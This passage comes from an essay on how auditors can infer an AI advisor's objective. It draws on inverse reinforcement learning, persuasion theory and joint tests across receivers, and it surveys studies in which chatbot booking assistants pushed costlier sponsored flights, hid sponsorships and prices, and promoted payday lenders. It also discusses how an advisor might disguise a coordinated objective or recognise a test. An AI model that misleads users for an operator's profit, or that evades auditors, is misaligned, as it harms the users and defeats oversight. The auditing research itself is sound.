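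A second environment, with different transitions or a different discount factor, can separate these motives. The same reward must satisfy the formula in both environments, which gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues show that if the environments differ enough, the reward is determined up to adding a constant, and they say that two environments are typically sufficient. But if the two are nearly alike, small errors in the measured frequencies can cause large errors in the reward.

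Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "differ enough" into a test that an experimenter can run before she observes any behaviour. For each action, she puts the matrices I − γT for the two environments side by side, then stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of situations. In 100 random trials with 18 situations and 5 actions, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. Small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues supply a safety margin for an experimenter who has only estimates.

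They also prove that no number of observed agents is enough to identify the reward if the environment has an *exogenous* variable, such as the wind, which changes independently of the agent's actions and everything else. The agent might like windy days for their own sake, but since it can't affect the wind, this preference never changes what it does.

An experimenter can respond by assuming the reward has a simple form. Rolland and colleagues tried this on a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. Once they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, existing capital and new investment, they could recover the weights exactly.

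She can also settle for predicting behaviour in a new environment, which may be possible without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues observed agents in a windy maze, each under different wind conditions, and learned nothing more about the reward after the fourth. They still couldn't identify it, but an agent trained on their best guess behaved optimally under a new pattern of wind.

Both papers assume that all observed agents have the same reward and that λ is known. Rolland and colleagues show that the bonus for varied behaviour can take other mathematical forms, but acknowledge that real people don't follow the idealised model.

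### What carries over to advisors

These theorems don't apply directly to an advisor, because a receiver's response to a recommendation depends on the advisor's whole rule. A left turn in a maze has the same effect whatever the agent does elsewhere, but a paid advisor that recommends slightly too many bad products can lose every sale. Auditors therefore can't rely on the rank test if they apply it directly to an advisor's recommendations.

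Experiments help with an advisor for the same basic reason they help in the maze. In the maze, each observed pattern of behaviour rules out some rewards through linear inequalities, and a new environment adds more inequalities. An advisor's expected payoff is also linear in its signalling scheme, and the set of schemes that receivers will follow doesn't depend on the advisor's objective. Each scheme the auditor observes therefore puts linear inequalities on the advisor's payoffs. As long as the objective stays the same, each new test condition either rules out more objectives or leaves the set of possible objectives unchanged.

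The negative result carries over too, because an advisor that can only recommend a product can't affect its quality. If the advice is given once and has no later effects, γ is 0 and the formula of Cao and colleagues reduces to f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), where v(s) stays undetermined however many environments the auditor tries. She therefore can't find out whether the advisor would like products to be good, which was also a limit of Mensch's test on ordinary records. This hardly matters while the advisor only advises shoppers, but it would matter if someone put the same advisor in charge of making the products.

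The largest doubt concerns how freely an auditor can experiment. Amin and Singh's experimenter can offer any gamble between any two situations, but an auditor of advisors can usually change only what the receiver wants, believes or can choose. Economists have studied how much the auditor could learn by changing what the receiver can choose.

### Recovering preferences from menus

Jakobsen (2024), in *Revealed Persuasion*, studies the persuasion model itself, so his results apply here without analogy. He proves that an analyst who sees only the receiver's side, and not the signals, can identify the advisor's preferences, apart from the choice of scale, if she has data on every finite menu of options. Any one of three kinds of data is enough: the receiver's ranking of the menus, how often he chooses each option from each menu, or just which options he sometimes chooses from each menu.

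We can picture the method with two sealed boxes, one containing prize A and the other prize B. The receiver prefers A, and the advisor knows which box is which. If the advisor also wants the receiver to have A, it tells him where A is. If it would rather he had B, it says nothing and leaves him to guess, because it can't deceive a rational receiver who knows its rule. The analyst can then keep A the same and vary B, for instance by making B a lottery ticket and changing its odds. The advisor values A and B equally at the point where it switches from telling the receiver where A is to saying nothing.

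Jakobsen's approach recovers more than Mensch's test because it assumes more. Mensch lets the advisor's payoff depend in any way on the action and the state. In Jakobsen's model, the advisor cares only about the outcome the receiver ends up with, and the analyst can attach the same outcome to different actions and states. The analyst also needs an unlimited supply of menus, and the advisor has to commit to its scheme and share the receiver's prior.

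Jakobsen finds one case in which the prior can't be identified. If the advisor and the receiver want the same things, the advisor reveals everything, so the receiver's choices don't depend on what he believed beforehand. Neither the list of chosen options nor the frequency of each choice in each state then reveals the prior. This doesn't matter to an auditor interested only in the objective.

She can also use his results to detect misplaced trust. If a receiver understands the advisor, he values each menu at what he will actually get from it. If he consistently values menus above that, he thinks the advisor's interests are closer to his own than they are.

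Other papers use the advisor's own rankings or choices as data. *An Axiomatic Model of Persuasion* (Jakobsen, 2021) shows that an analyst can identify all of the model's parameters from how the advisor ranks different ways of informing the receiver. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka, 2025), the advisor chooses which menu the receiver gets, and the analyst can also infer the advisor's costs of acquiring information and managing the receiver's bias from these choices. But an auditor can seldom get an advisor to rank menus or information sources truthfully, especially if the advisor knows why she wants the ranking.

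No auditor will have data on every menu, but she can still use the idea behind the boxes. She needs an alternative whose value to the advisor she knows, and a way to adjust that value until the advisor changes its advice.

### Paying the advisor for a lost sale

In the running example, the auditor can create such an alternative by paying the advisor an amount m whenever the receiver declines to buy. We scale m so that a payment of 1 is worth as much to the advisor as selling a good product.

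A bad sale still brings the advisor 1 − c, but the advisor now gives up m to make it. If m is below 1 − c, the sale is still worth making, and the advisor recommends 3/7 of the bad products as before. Once m exceeds 1 − c, the advisor does better when receivers decline bad products, so it stops recommending them. It keeps recommending good products as long as m is below 1. The payment at which it stops recommending bad products is 1 − c, so observing that payment reveals c.

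The auditor finds this point by halving the range, as in the second stage of Amin and Singh's search. Here is the search for the advisor that gives half weight to the buyer's interests. The advisor's c is 2/3, but the auditor doesn't know this.

| Step | Payment m | Does it recommend bad products? | Range left for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | No | 0.625 to 0.75 |
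| 4 | 0.3125 | Yes | 0.625 to 0.6875 |
| 10 | 0.3330 | Yes | 0.6660 to 0.6670 |

Unlike ordinary records, the first step alone lets the auditor distinguish this advisor from the pure commission-seller, which would still recommend bad products at a payment of 0.5. After ten steps the range is 1/1024 wide, so the auditor knows c to about 0.001.

Each step needs several queries, because the advisor recommends only some of the bad products even when it wants to sell them all. If the auditor asks about ten bad products and the advisor recommends any of them, she knows that m is still below 1 − c. If it recommends none, she concludes that m is above 1 − c. This conclusion can be wrong, because an advisor that wants to sell all ten has a (4/7)¹⁰ chance, or about 0.4%, of recommending none. Over the whole search of 100 queries, the chance of any such mistake is less than 4%.

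The payment is hard to measure in units of a good sale because the auditor may not know what a good sale is worth to the advisor. She can instead promise that whenever a receiver declines, another customer will buy a good product with probability m. That promise is worth exactly m good sales to the advisor. It also avoids assuming that the advisor wants money, which is doubtful for a language model.

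### How the search goes wrong

The advisor may not believe that the auditor will pay. If it thinks the chance of payment is only 50%, a promise of m is worth m/2 to it. The advisor with c = 2/3 then keeps pushing bad products until m reaches 2/3, and the auditor concludes that c is 1/3. Such doubt always makes the advisor seem to mind bad sales less than it does.

The auditor can correct for constant doubt with a second search, raising the payment until the advisor stops recommending good products as well. With full trust, it would stop recommending bad products at 1/3 and good ones at 1. With 50% trust, it stops at 2/3 and 2. The ratio is 1/3 in both cases, which gives the right value of c. But larger promises may be harder to believe, and then the ratio is wrong too. If the advisor thinks the whole situation is a test, it may expect neither payments nor customers, and the auditor learns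 little about its objective from the search.

The advisor's mistakes can also mislead the auditor. Suppose it no longer wants to sell bad products but still recommends 5% of them by accident. Ten queries then have a 40% chance of producing at least one accidental recommendation, which would lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that the payment was too low. She can instead make 30 queries at each step and conclude that the advisor is recommending bad products deliberately only if it recommends at least six. This reduces the chance of error at each step to at most 0.3%, but the search takes 300 queries.

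Mistakes are harder to deal with if they become more common when the choice is close. Suppose the advisor behaves like the agent of Cao and colleagues, and the receivers would buy on any recommendation. If P is the share of bad products it recommends, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = (1 − c − m) / λ.

The switch is no longer sharp, but the auditor can still estimate c from how often the advisor recommends bad products. With λ = 0.1 and c = 2/3, the advisor recommends about 70% of them at a payment of 0.25 and about 24% at 0.45. A straight line through the two values of log(P / (1 − P)) crosses zero at a payment of about 1/3, which gives c. The slope of the line gives λ, so she doesn't need to know it beforehand.

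However, her estimate of c is much less precise than the halving search's, which requires an advisor that always answers the same query the same way. Even if she already knows λ and asks all her questions near the switching point, the standard error after N queries is 2λ/√N. This is about 0.02 after 100 queries, and she would need 40,000 to reduce it to 0.001.

The advisor may also misjudge the receiver. If it wrongly thinks that he needs to be 75% sure before buying, it recommends only 1/7 of the bad products even while it is still trying to sell them. The chance that it recommends none of ten bad products rises from 0.4% to 21%. If it recommended none at the second step in the table, the auditor would rule out the true value of c and end up with an estimate near 0.75. All eight later steps would then come out "yes", which should make her suspicious enough to repeat the second step.

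Some misjudgements by the advisor do no harm. If it thinks the receiver follows its advice only half the time, it expects fewer sales per recommendation, but each sale still earns it 1 − c and costs it m, so it stops at the same payment. But if it thinks the receiver will ignore its advice, it expects the advice to have no effect on its payoff, and the auditor learns nothing from that advice.

Even a search that finds the right switching point can leave the advisor's motive uncertain. Suppose an advisor that cares only about its commission believes that a customer who gets a bad product will take her business elsewhere, costing it 2/3 of a sale. A bad sale is then worth only 1/3 to it, so it stops recommending bad products when the payment reaches 1/3, just like an advisor that gives half weight to the buyer's interests. Cao and colleagues describe this confusion between immediate and later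 rewards, and a second environment can remove it here too. If the auditor tells the advisor that the customer is about to move abroad and will never return, the commission-seller keeps recommending bad products until the payment reaches 1, while the other advisor still stops at 1/3.

All of these methods assume that the objective stays the same while the conditions change. But a human advisor who hears about a payment for lost sales may conclude that his employer wants him to be more careful, and change what he is aiming for. A language model may treat the offer as an instruction. If either happens, the auditor can learn from the payment at which the advice changes how the advisor responds to the offer, but not what value the advisor puts on a bad sale when there is no offer.

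## Why advice to many receivers must be tested jointly

The payment search and the other experiments so far test the advisor with one receiver at a time. That is enough if the advisor values each sale separately, but some objectives depend on what several receivers do together. A campaign consultant needs a majority of the voters, and a sales agent may get a bonus only when both partners in a household sign up. Such an advisor can treat each receiver exactly as an ordinary commission seller would, and its objective then shows only in which receivers it misleads at the same time.

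### Public and private signals

An advisor can send every receiver the same *public* signal, such as an advertisement or a published rating, or send each receiver a *private* signal that may differ from the others, as when a chatbot talks to customers separately. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, point out that private signals inform receivers and also coordinate their actions, because the advisor can correlate what it tells one receiver with what it tells another.

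The standard model comes from *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019). In its basic version, each receiver has two options, such as buying or not buying, and her payoff depends only on her own choice and the state. The advisor's payoff can depend on exactly who buys. *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko and Barman, 2016) restates the solution for two states, assuming that the advisor never loses from an extra buyer. The advisor recommends a good product to everyone, and a bad one to each receiver no more often than she will tolerate, which is 3/7 of the time in the running example. Within those limits, it can choose how often to mislead each possible set of receivers.

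### Two receivers

Suppose Ann and Ben, a couple, ask the same advisor about the same product in separate conversations, and each decides whether to buy one. Both are like the receiver in the running example. Three advisors differ only in what earns them money:

- The commission-seller earns a fixed amount per purchase, as before.
- The all-or-nothing advisor earns a bonus only if both partners buy.
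- The one-is-enough advisor earns a bonus if at least one of them buys.

If the advisor recommends a bad product to each partner 3/7 of the time, and to both partners with probability j, then exactly one partner receives a bad recommendation with probability 6/7 − 2j, and at least one does with probability 6/7 − j.

The all-or-nothing advisor does best when j is as large as possible. Since j can't exceed either partner's own rate, its maximum is 3/7, which the advisor reaches by always giving both partners the same advice. The one-is-enough advisor does best when j is as small as possible, so it never misleads both partners about the same product. The commission-seller averages 6/7 of a sale from each bad product whatever j is, so it does equally well with any correlation. If it decides independently for each partner, j is 3/7 × 3/7, or 9/49.

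| Advisor | Rate for Ann | Rate for Ben | Joint rate | Of 70 bad products: to both / to one / to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 30 / 0 / 40 |
| One-is-enough | 3/7 | 3/7 | 0 | 0 / 60 / 10 |
| Commission-seller, deciding separately | 3/7 | 3/7 | 9/49 | 13 / 34 / 23 |

An auditor who poses as Ann a thousand times and then as Ben a thousand times will find a rate of about 3/7 in every case. The payment search doesn't help either. Suppose the auditor pays the advisor whenever Ann declines, without knowing what a bonus is worth to it. Each of the three advisors stops recommending good products to Ann at the same payment as bad ones. The auditor correctly concludes that the advisor doesn't care about quality, but learns nothing about its interest in the couple.

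Ann and Ben have no reason to notice anything either, because each receiver's expected payoff depends only on the advice she herself gets, as *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) observes. They would find out if they compared their advice. With the one-is-enough advisor, two recommendations mean the product is certainly good, and a single one means it is certainly bad. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang study how much an advisor loses by protecting itself against such leaks in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024).

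An auditor can turn this into a test by stating in both profiles that the couple discuss every purchase. The one-is-enough advisor then does best by giving both the same advice, so its joint rate rises from 0 to 3/7. The all-or-nothing advisor already did this, so its advice stays the same.

### Why the same product matters

The gap between single and joint tests doesn't depend on the numbers in this example. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2023) proves that once the state is fixed, rationality restricts what each receiver can believe but not how the receivers' beliefs depend on one another. To see why, suppose one signaling scheme works for Ann and another works for Ben. Within each state, the advisor can link their signals in any way that doesn't change how often each person gets each signal. Ann therefore draws the same conclusion from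 each signal as before, and so does Ben.

The advisor's problem therefore has two stages: choosing what each receiver will believe, and then choosing how to correlate those beliefs. Testing receivers one at a time measures only the result of the first stage.

In one of the paper's examples, a manager's project is equally likely to be in a good or a bad state, and the manager needs at least one of two workers to stay optimistic in the bad state. The manager's best scheme is then to pick one worker at random, let her believe there is a 2/3 chance that the project is in the good state, and tell the other the truth. Each worker, tested alone, seems to get the truth half the time.

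The auditor has to hold the state fixed, because otherwise she can see coordination that isn't there. The commission-seller that decides separately for Ann and Ben recommends 60% of all products to each. If the two sets of recommendations were unrelated, it would recommend 36% of products to both. It recommends 43% to both because it always recommends the good ones to each of them.

She must also use the same bad product for both partners. If the advisor chooses independently for each product, asking about one for Ann and another for Ben gives a joint rate of 9/49 whatever the objective is.

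With proper pairs, the test is quick. Recommending a bad product to both partners even once rules out the one-is-enough advisor, and recommending a bad product to only one partner rules out the all-or-nothing advisor. If the advisor is one of these two, the chance that six pairs won't identify it is at most (4/7)⁶, or 3.5%. Real advisors make mistakes, so in practice the auditor would need enough pairs to compare how often each outcome occurs.

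### What a joint rate says about the objective

More generally, let v₁ be what the advisor earns when one partner buys, and v₂ what it earns when both do. On a bad product it expects

(6/7 − 2j)v₁ + jv₂ = (6/7)v₁ + j(v₂ − 2v₁).

The advisor therefore does best when its recommendations to buy overlap as much as possible if two sales together are worth more than twice one sale, and as little as possible if they are worth less. An objective is *supermodular* if a buyer adds more value when others also buy, and *submodular* if a buyer adds less. Arieli and Babichenko prove that, with any number of receivers, an advisor with a supermodular objective does best by making its recommendations to buy as correlated as possible.

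The commission-seller is indifferent between overlapping and split recommendations, so overlap alone doesn't prove a supermodular objective. To distinguish the commission-seller from the all-or-nothing advisor, the auditor can offer a small payment whenever exactly one partner buys a bad product. The commission-seller loses nothing by splitting its recommendations, so it accepts any positive amount. The all-or-nothing advisor gives up one bonus for every two products it splits, so it accepts only more than half a bonus per split product.

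Honest advisors can also give correlated advice. If an honest advisor runs each product once through a sensor that passes 3/7 of the bad ones, and tells everyone the result, its joint rate is 3/7, the same as the all-or-nothing advisor's. Testing with an unmistakably bad product distinguishes the two here too, because the honest advisor stops recommending it. A joint rate near zero is harder to explain innocently, since an advisor that honestly thinks a product suits Ann should usually think it suits Ben, barring exceptions such as a shop with only one left in stock.

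The one-is-enough advisor can avoid suspicion by deciding separately whether to mislead each partner. It then misleads at least one partner on 47 of the 70 bad products instead of 60. Including the 30 good products, it earns a bonus on 77 products instead of 90. It loses about a seventh of its income but leaves no sign of its objective in the joint record.

An advisor that decides separately for each receiver loses only a moderate amount, even in larger groups. Dughmi and Xu show that with two states and a submodular objective that an extra buyer never lowers, such an advisor achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the value achievable with the best coordination. To see where the 63% comes from, suppose the advisor wants to mislead at least one of n receivers and can mislead each of them only 1/n of the time. If it misleads them one at a time, in turn, it always succeeds. If it decides separately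 for each, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 65% for ten receivers and approaches 63% as n grows.

This disguise also works for many objectives at once, because the separate scheme depends only on what the receivers will accept. It is less reliable when there are more states. Dughmi and Xu prove that with m states, no scheme chosen without regard to the objective can guarantee more than 1/√(m−1) of the best result. With 101 states, that limit is a tenth.

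An all-or-nothing advisor, which profits only if every receiver buys, gives up much more profit by deciding separately for each receiver. With ten receivers, it would mislead all of them about only one bad product in 4,800. To profit from bad products more often than that, it has to coordinate its advice, which a joint test can detect.

### Three voters

With a third receiver, the joint rate for the first two depends on who the third is. Suppose a committee of three votes on whether to buy the product, and each member votes yes if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. The advisor talks to each member privately and gets paid if at least two vote yes.

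Misleading only one member about a bad product achieves nothing, and misleading all three wastes a vote, so the advisor misleads exactly two members or none. Each member belongs to two of the three possible pairs, and the advisor can mislead her on 3/7 of the bad products, so it misleads each pair on 3/14 of them. Across the three pairs, it wins the vote on 9/14 of the bad products, or 45 out of 70, compared with 30 if it used a public signal.

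A formula that Babichenko and Barman take from Arieli and Babichenko confirms the total. List the members' limits from largest to smallest as a₁, …, aₙ. The highest probability with which the advisor can mislead exactly k members at once is the smallest value, over m from 0 to k − 1, of

(aₘ₊₁ + … + aₙ) / (k − m).

Any group of k members includes at least k − m who are not among the first m, so each success uses up at least k − m of the remaining members' combined limits. Here k = 2 and all three limits are 3/7. Dividing the sum of the remaining limits by k − m gives 9/14 for m = 0 and 6/7 for m = 1, and the smaller value is 9/14.

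Now suppose the auditor changes only the third member. If she tests products herself, the advisor can't mislead her and has to mislead the other two together. If she votes yes whatever she hears, the advisor needs to mislead only one of the other two, so it misleads them one at a time.

| Third member | Rate for each of the first two | Joint rate for the first two | Bad products that win the vote, of 70 |
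|---|---|---|---|
| Like the others | 3/7 | 3/14 | 45 |
| Can't be misled | 3/7 | 3/7 | 30 |
| Always votes yes | 3/7 | 0 | 60 |

The first two members' own rates are the same in all three committees. An auditor who tested only the second committee might think the advisor was all-or-nothing, and if she tested only the third, she might think it was one-is-enough. The changes in the joint rate across all three committees point to a majority objective, because an advisor that wanted both of the first two members would keep their joint rate at 3/7 throughout.

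In *Discriminatory Persuasion*, Chan, Li and Wang (2015) find a similar pattern when some voters are harder to convince than others. The advisor's best scheme uses several winning coalitions, and a voter can't tell from her own signal which one she is in.

Single tests sometimes detect a group objective. Suppose Ben will now buy only if he is 75% sure, so the advisor can mislead him at most 1/7 of the time. The all-or-nothing advisor gains nothing from misleading Ann more often than that, so its rate for Ann may fall from 3/7 to 1/7 even though nothing about Ann has changed. But it loses nothing by leaving her rate at 3/7, so if her rate stays the same, the auditor learns little.

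The committee example assumes that members vote on their own beliefs without thinking about how the others will vote. A more careful member who hears "yes" would consider when her vote matters. If the product is good, all three members hear "yes", and the other two carry the vote without her. Her vote decides the result only when the product is bad and the advisor has misled her and one other member, so she should vote no. *Persuading Strategic Voters* shows that, unless the voting rule requires unanimity, the best scheme under which sincere voting remains sensible never lets one voter decide the result. In a committee of three, all members must then vote the same way, so the joint rate for each pair becomes 3/7 even when the members are alike. The auditor therefore also has to consider how sophisticated the advisor thinks the voters are.

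### The cost of testing a population

With n receivers there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten receivers and 4,950 for a hundred. The auditor doesn't need a separate experiment for each pair, because asking about one product on behalf of all n receivers covers every pair at once. But she still has to compare every pair, and if she allows a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of the 4,950, she should expect about 250 false alarms from an advisor that doesn't coordinate its advice.

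Testing pairs of members may not be enough either. Another advisor to the committee of three might mislead all three members with probability 3/14, each member alone with probability 3/14, and nobody with probability 1/7. It would mislead each member and each pair as often as the majority advisor does, but it would win the vote on only 15 of the 70 bad products, compared with the majority advisor's 45.

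Observing all three members together can also greatly reduce the number of bad products an auditor needs. A majority advisor misleads each pair with probability 3/14, or 21%, while an advisor that decides separately for each member does so with probability 9/49, or 18%. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, an auditor who observes only one pair would need about 1,300 bad products to tell these rates apart. But the majority advisor never misleads exactly one member or all three, while the separate advisor does so about half the time. An auditor who observes the full committee would therefore have about a 98% chance of detecting the separate advisor with six bad products.

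Joint testing is difficult because n receivers allow 2ⁿ patterns of who gets a recommendation. There are 8 for the committee, 1,024 for ten receivers and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred, which is too many to estimate the probability of each. Changing the receivers' profiles multiplies the work. If each of ten receivers can have any of three profiles, there are 59,049 possible groups, or 66 if it doesn't matter which receiver has which profile.

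An auditor can avoid most of this if she assumes that the advisor cares only about how many receivers buy. She then has to record only a count from 0 to n. Suppose an advisor needs 51 of 100 voters to approve a product and can mislead each voter about at most 3/7 of the bad products. Its best scheme misleads exactly 51 voters about 84% of the bad products and nobody about the rest. An advisor that decides separately for each voter would mislead about 43 voters per bad product, with a standard deviation of about five. The auditor can easily tell the two apart after a handful of products, although each product takes 100 queries.

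The assumption fails if the advisor is interested in particular people, such as two board members among a hundred employees, because the total would hardly change. An auditor who suspects this needs some idea of whom to look at.

### When separate conversations can be linked

A language model that advises customers in separate conversations may have no way to coordinate its advice. If nothing from Ann's conversation carries over to Ben's, the model's random choices in the two conversations are independent. The chance that it recommends a given product to both customers is then the chance for Ann multiplied by the chance for Ben. To coordinate its advice, the model needs shared memory, shared context, or a rule that depends on who is asking.

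Shared memory includes notes that the model keeps between sessions and a customer database that it can search. With either one, the model can look up what it told Ann before it answers Ben. Shared context means the model handles several receivers in the same session, for example when a company asks it to write personal messages to a list of clients, or when it advises a committee whose members it can see. Shared context is also the most likely way for the model to learn what the third voter is like.

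A rule based on receivers' attributes requires no communication. Suppose the model divides each product's serial number by 7 and recommends bad products to women if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2, to men if it is 3, 4 or 5, and to nobody if it is 6. Ann and Ben each receive recommendations for 3/7 of the bad products, but never for the same one. A model is unlikely to learn this exact rule, but it can use any detail of the product in place of the serial number.

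The auditor can find such a rule without testing both partners together. She asks about the same bad product in many new conversations. A model that chooses at random recommends it in about 43% of them, while one that follows the rule recommends it in all or none. She can also calculate the joint rate from separate conversations by multiplying Ann's and Ben's rates for each product and averaging over products. If she changes Ben's profile to that of a woman, the couple's joint rate rises from 0 to 3/7, which shows that the rule depends on gender.

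If an advisor uses memory to coordinate its advice to different receivers, the auditor has to leave the memory on and let the advisor deal with the whole group. Starting a new conversation for each query helps keep the advisor from recognising a test, but wiping its memory as well would stop it from coordinating this way. Testing the whole group with memory on can, however, make the test easier to recognise.

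## What altered profiles and incentives have revealed in AI advisors

Researchers have mostly run simpler tests on AI advisors than these joint ones. They test one receiver at a time and usually supply the incentive themselves, by telling the model that its operator earns more from certain products. They can then see whether the advice changes, for whom, and by how much.

### A dearer flight that pays a commission

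In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as booking assistants on a travel website. In each trial, a user asked for help with a flight on a fixed route and date. The model could see a cheap flight and one from a sponsoring airline that cost nearly twice as much. The company earned a commission on sponsoring airlines' tickets and, in its system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model), asked the model to give those airlines priority. The researchers worded this as a suggestion so that a model could put the user first without disobeying.

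The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They also varied the user's apparent wealth by including details that suggested a privileged or disadvantaged background. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, user type and reasoning setting.

The user didn't know which flights were available, but the model had both prices, so missing price information can't explain why it recommended the more expensive flight.

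In the paper's April 2026 version, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok-4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking is out of date.

In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that had no sponsor. Grok-4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the settings. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so an auditor who only checked facts would not have caught what the replies withheld. On average, 65% of the replies that brought up the sponsored flight didn't say it was sponsored, and 21% concealed its price.

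The models differed most when the sponsor was harmful. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt instructed the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of its replies, while the other nine models in this test did so in at least 60%.

### Why richer users got worse advice

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of privileged users and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of privileged users. For disadvantaged users, the paper reports Gemini's rate as 27% in one place and 0% in another, both far below 74%. Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost alike.

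At least two objectives would produce this gap. An advisor that gave some weight to the user's interests and some to the company's would recommend the more expensive flight to rich users first, because the cheaper flight is better for everyone but the extra cost matters less to the rich. An advisor that optimized only for commission would also recommend the more expensive flight mainly to people who could afford it, because nobody else would buy it.

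To separate the two interests, Wu and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they stated the user's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted the equation

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γ r c_s,

where P is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, c_s is the price of that flight, c_n is the price of the other one, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The coefficient α is the model's basic tendency to favour the sponsor. β measures how much it responds to the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth, and γ how much it responds to the commission. For most models β was positive, while γ was often close to zero. Part of the reason may be that some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate.

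*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, with 100 trials for each combination. The table shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

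When the commission rose from 1% to 20%, the rate changed by five points at most, and not always upwards. When the user's wealth rose from $500 to $200,000, the rate went up by 78 to 80 points. Most of that increase came between $500 and $5,000, a range that includes the sponsored flights' prices of $1,200 to $1,500.

In the payment search described earlier, the auditor learned an advisor's objective by changing what it would earn. Here a twentyfold change in earnings barely affected the rate, even at $5,000, where it could have changed much more. An advisor that weighed the commission against the user's interests should have responded. The results better fit a model that follows an instruction to favour certain airlines, as long as the customer can plausibly pay.

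When Wu and colleagues gave the user only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 82.3% of the time. This advice doesn't help the user and is unlikely to earn the company a commission. A model that gives it is probably applying the instruction without accounting for who benefits.

### A replication and its three silent errors

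Maier and colleagues also repeated the main experiments on ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to privileged users. These results are good support for the original findings, since the first study did not include these ten models.

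The replication nearly failed, however. In these studies a second language model, the judge, reads each reply and classifies it. When Maier and colleagues first wrote their program from the published description, it ran normally but gave badly wrong results for three reasons:

- They allowed the judge only 64 tokens (fragments of words) per answer. One judge used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the rate of sponsored recommendations came out as 4.7% instead of roughly 65%.
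- Some models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning, so the program stored a blank reply.
- The judge could read the advisor's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It concluded that the advisor had told the user about the sponsorship. The rate of concealment came out as 3% instead of about 96%.

An auditor who made only the first mistake would have cleared these models of favouring sponsors.

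The choice of judge affects the measured rate even when the program works. For the same 1,000 replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% under one judge, 65% under another and 71% under a third. That spread is wider than the average gap between privileged and disadvantaged users in the original study. An auditor can therefore trust a comparison between two profiles under the same judge more than either rate by itself.

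Maier and colleagues also report that their α for GPT-3.5, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86, but the two numbers may be in different units. Theirs is a log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69%. The original values may be probabilities, since they all lie between 0 and 1. For Claude 4.5 Opus with extended thinking, all three original coefficients are 0. If these were log-odds, the model would have recommended the sponsored flight half the time, but in the main experiment it never recommended that flight to privileged users. If the original values are probabilities, 69% should be compared with 86%.

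In the replication, Maier and colleagues also tested what users can do for themselves. They appended a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models, and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. The instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight probably caused most of the drop, although the paper's title credits the table. When a different request gave the open-weight models that instruction without asking for a table, their rate fell to 2.4%.

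The wording of test queries can hide steering from an auditor. Queries that ask for the cheapest acceptable flight would reveal almost none, although the same models favour the sponsor when a user simply asks for help.

### Whom the model is told to serve

An operator can also tell the model which party to act for. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, cites an experiment by Wadi and Ma (2026) that varied which party a shopping agent acted for. The main finding, given in their paper's subtitle, is that "role assignment induces sponsorship bias".

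Wu and colleagues tried something similar with their booking assistants, telling them to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models moved in the expected direction, though often only part of the way. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini did not, and in all but one case they recommended the sponsored flight much more often than before. They often recommended it more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it much less often under all three instructions, even the one to serve only the company.

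GPT-4o was more predictable when Maier and colleagues ran the same test. It recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials with the original prompt, 26% when told to serve only the customer, 35% when told to weigh both equally, and 47% when told to serve only the company. The original prompt only suggested giving sponsors priority, but it had about the same effect as an order to ignore the customer's interests.

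Because the system prompt can change the advice this much, the advice's objective depends on both the model and the prompt. An auditor who tests a model without the operator's prompt is testing a different advisor from the one customers use.

### Steering through the question

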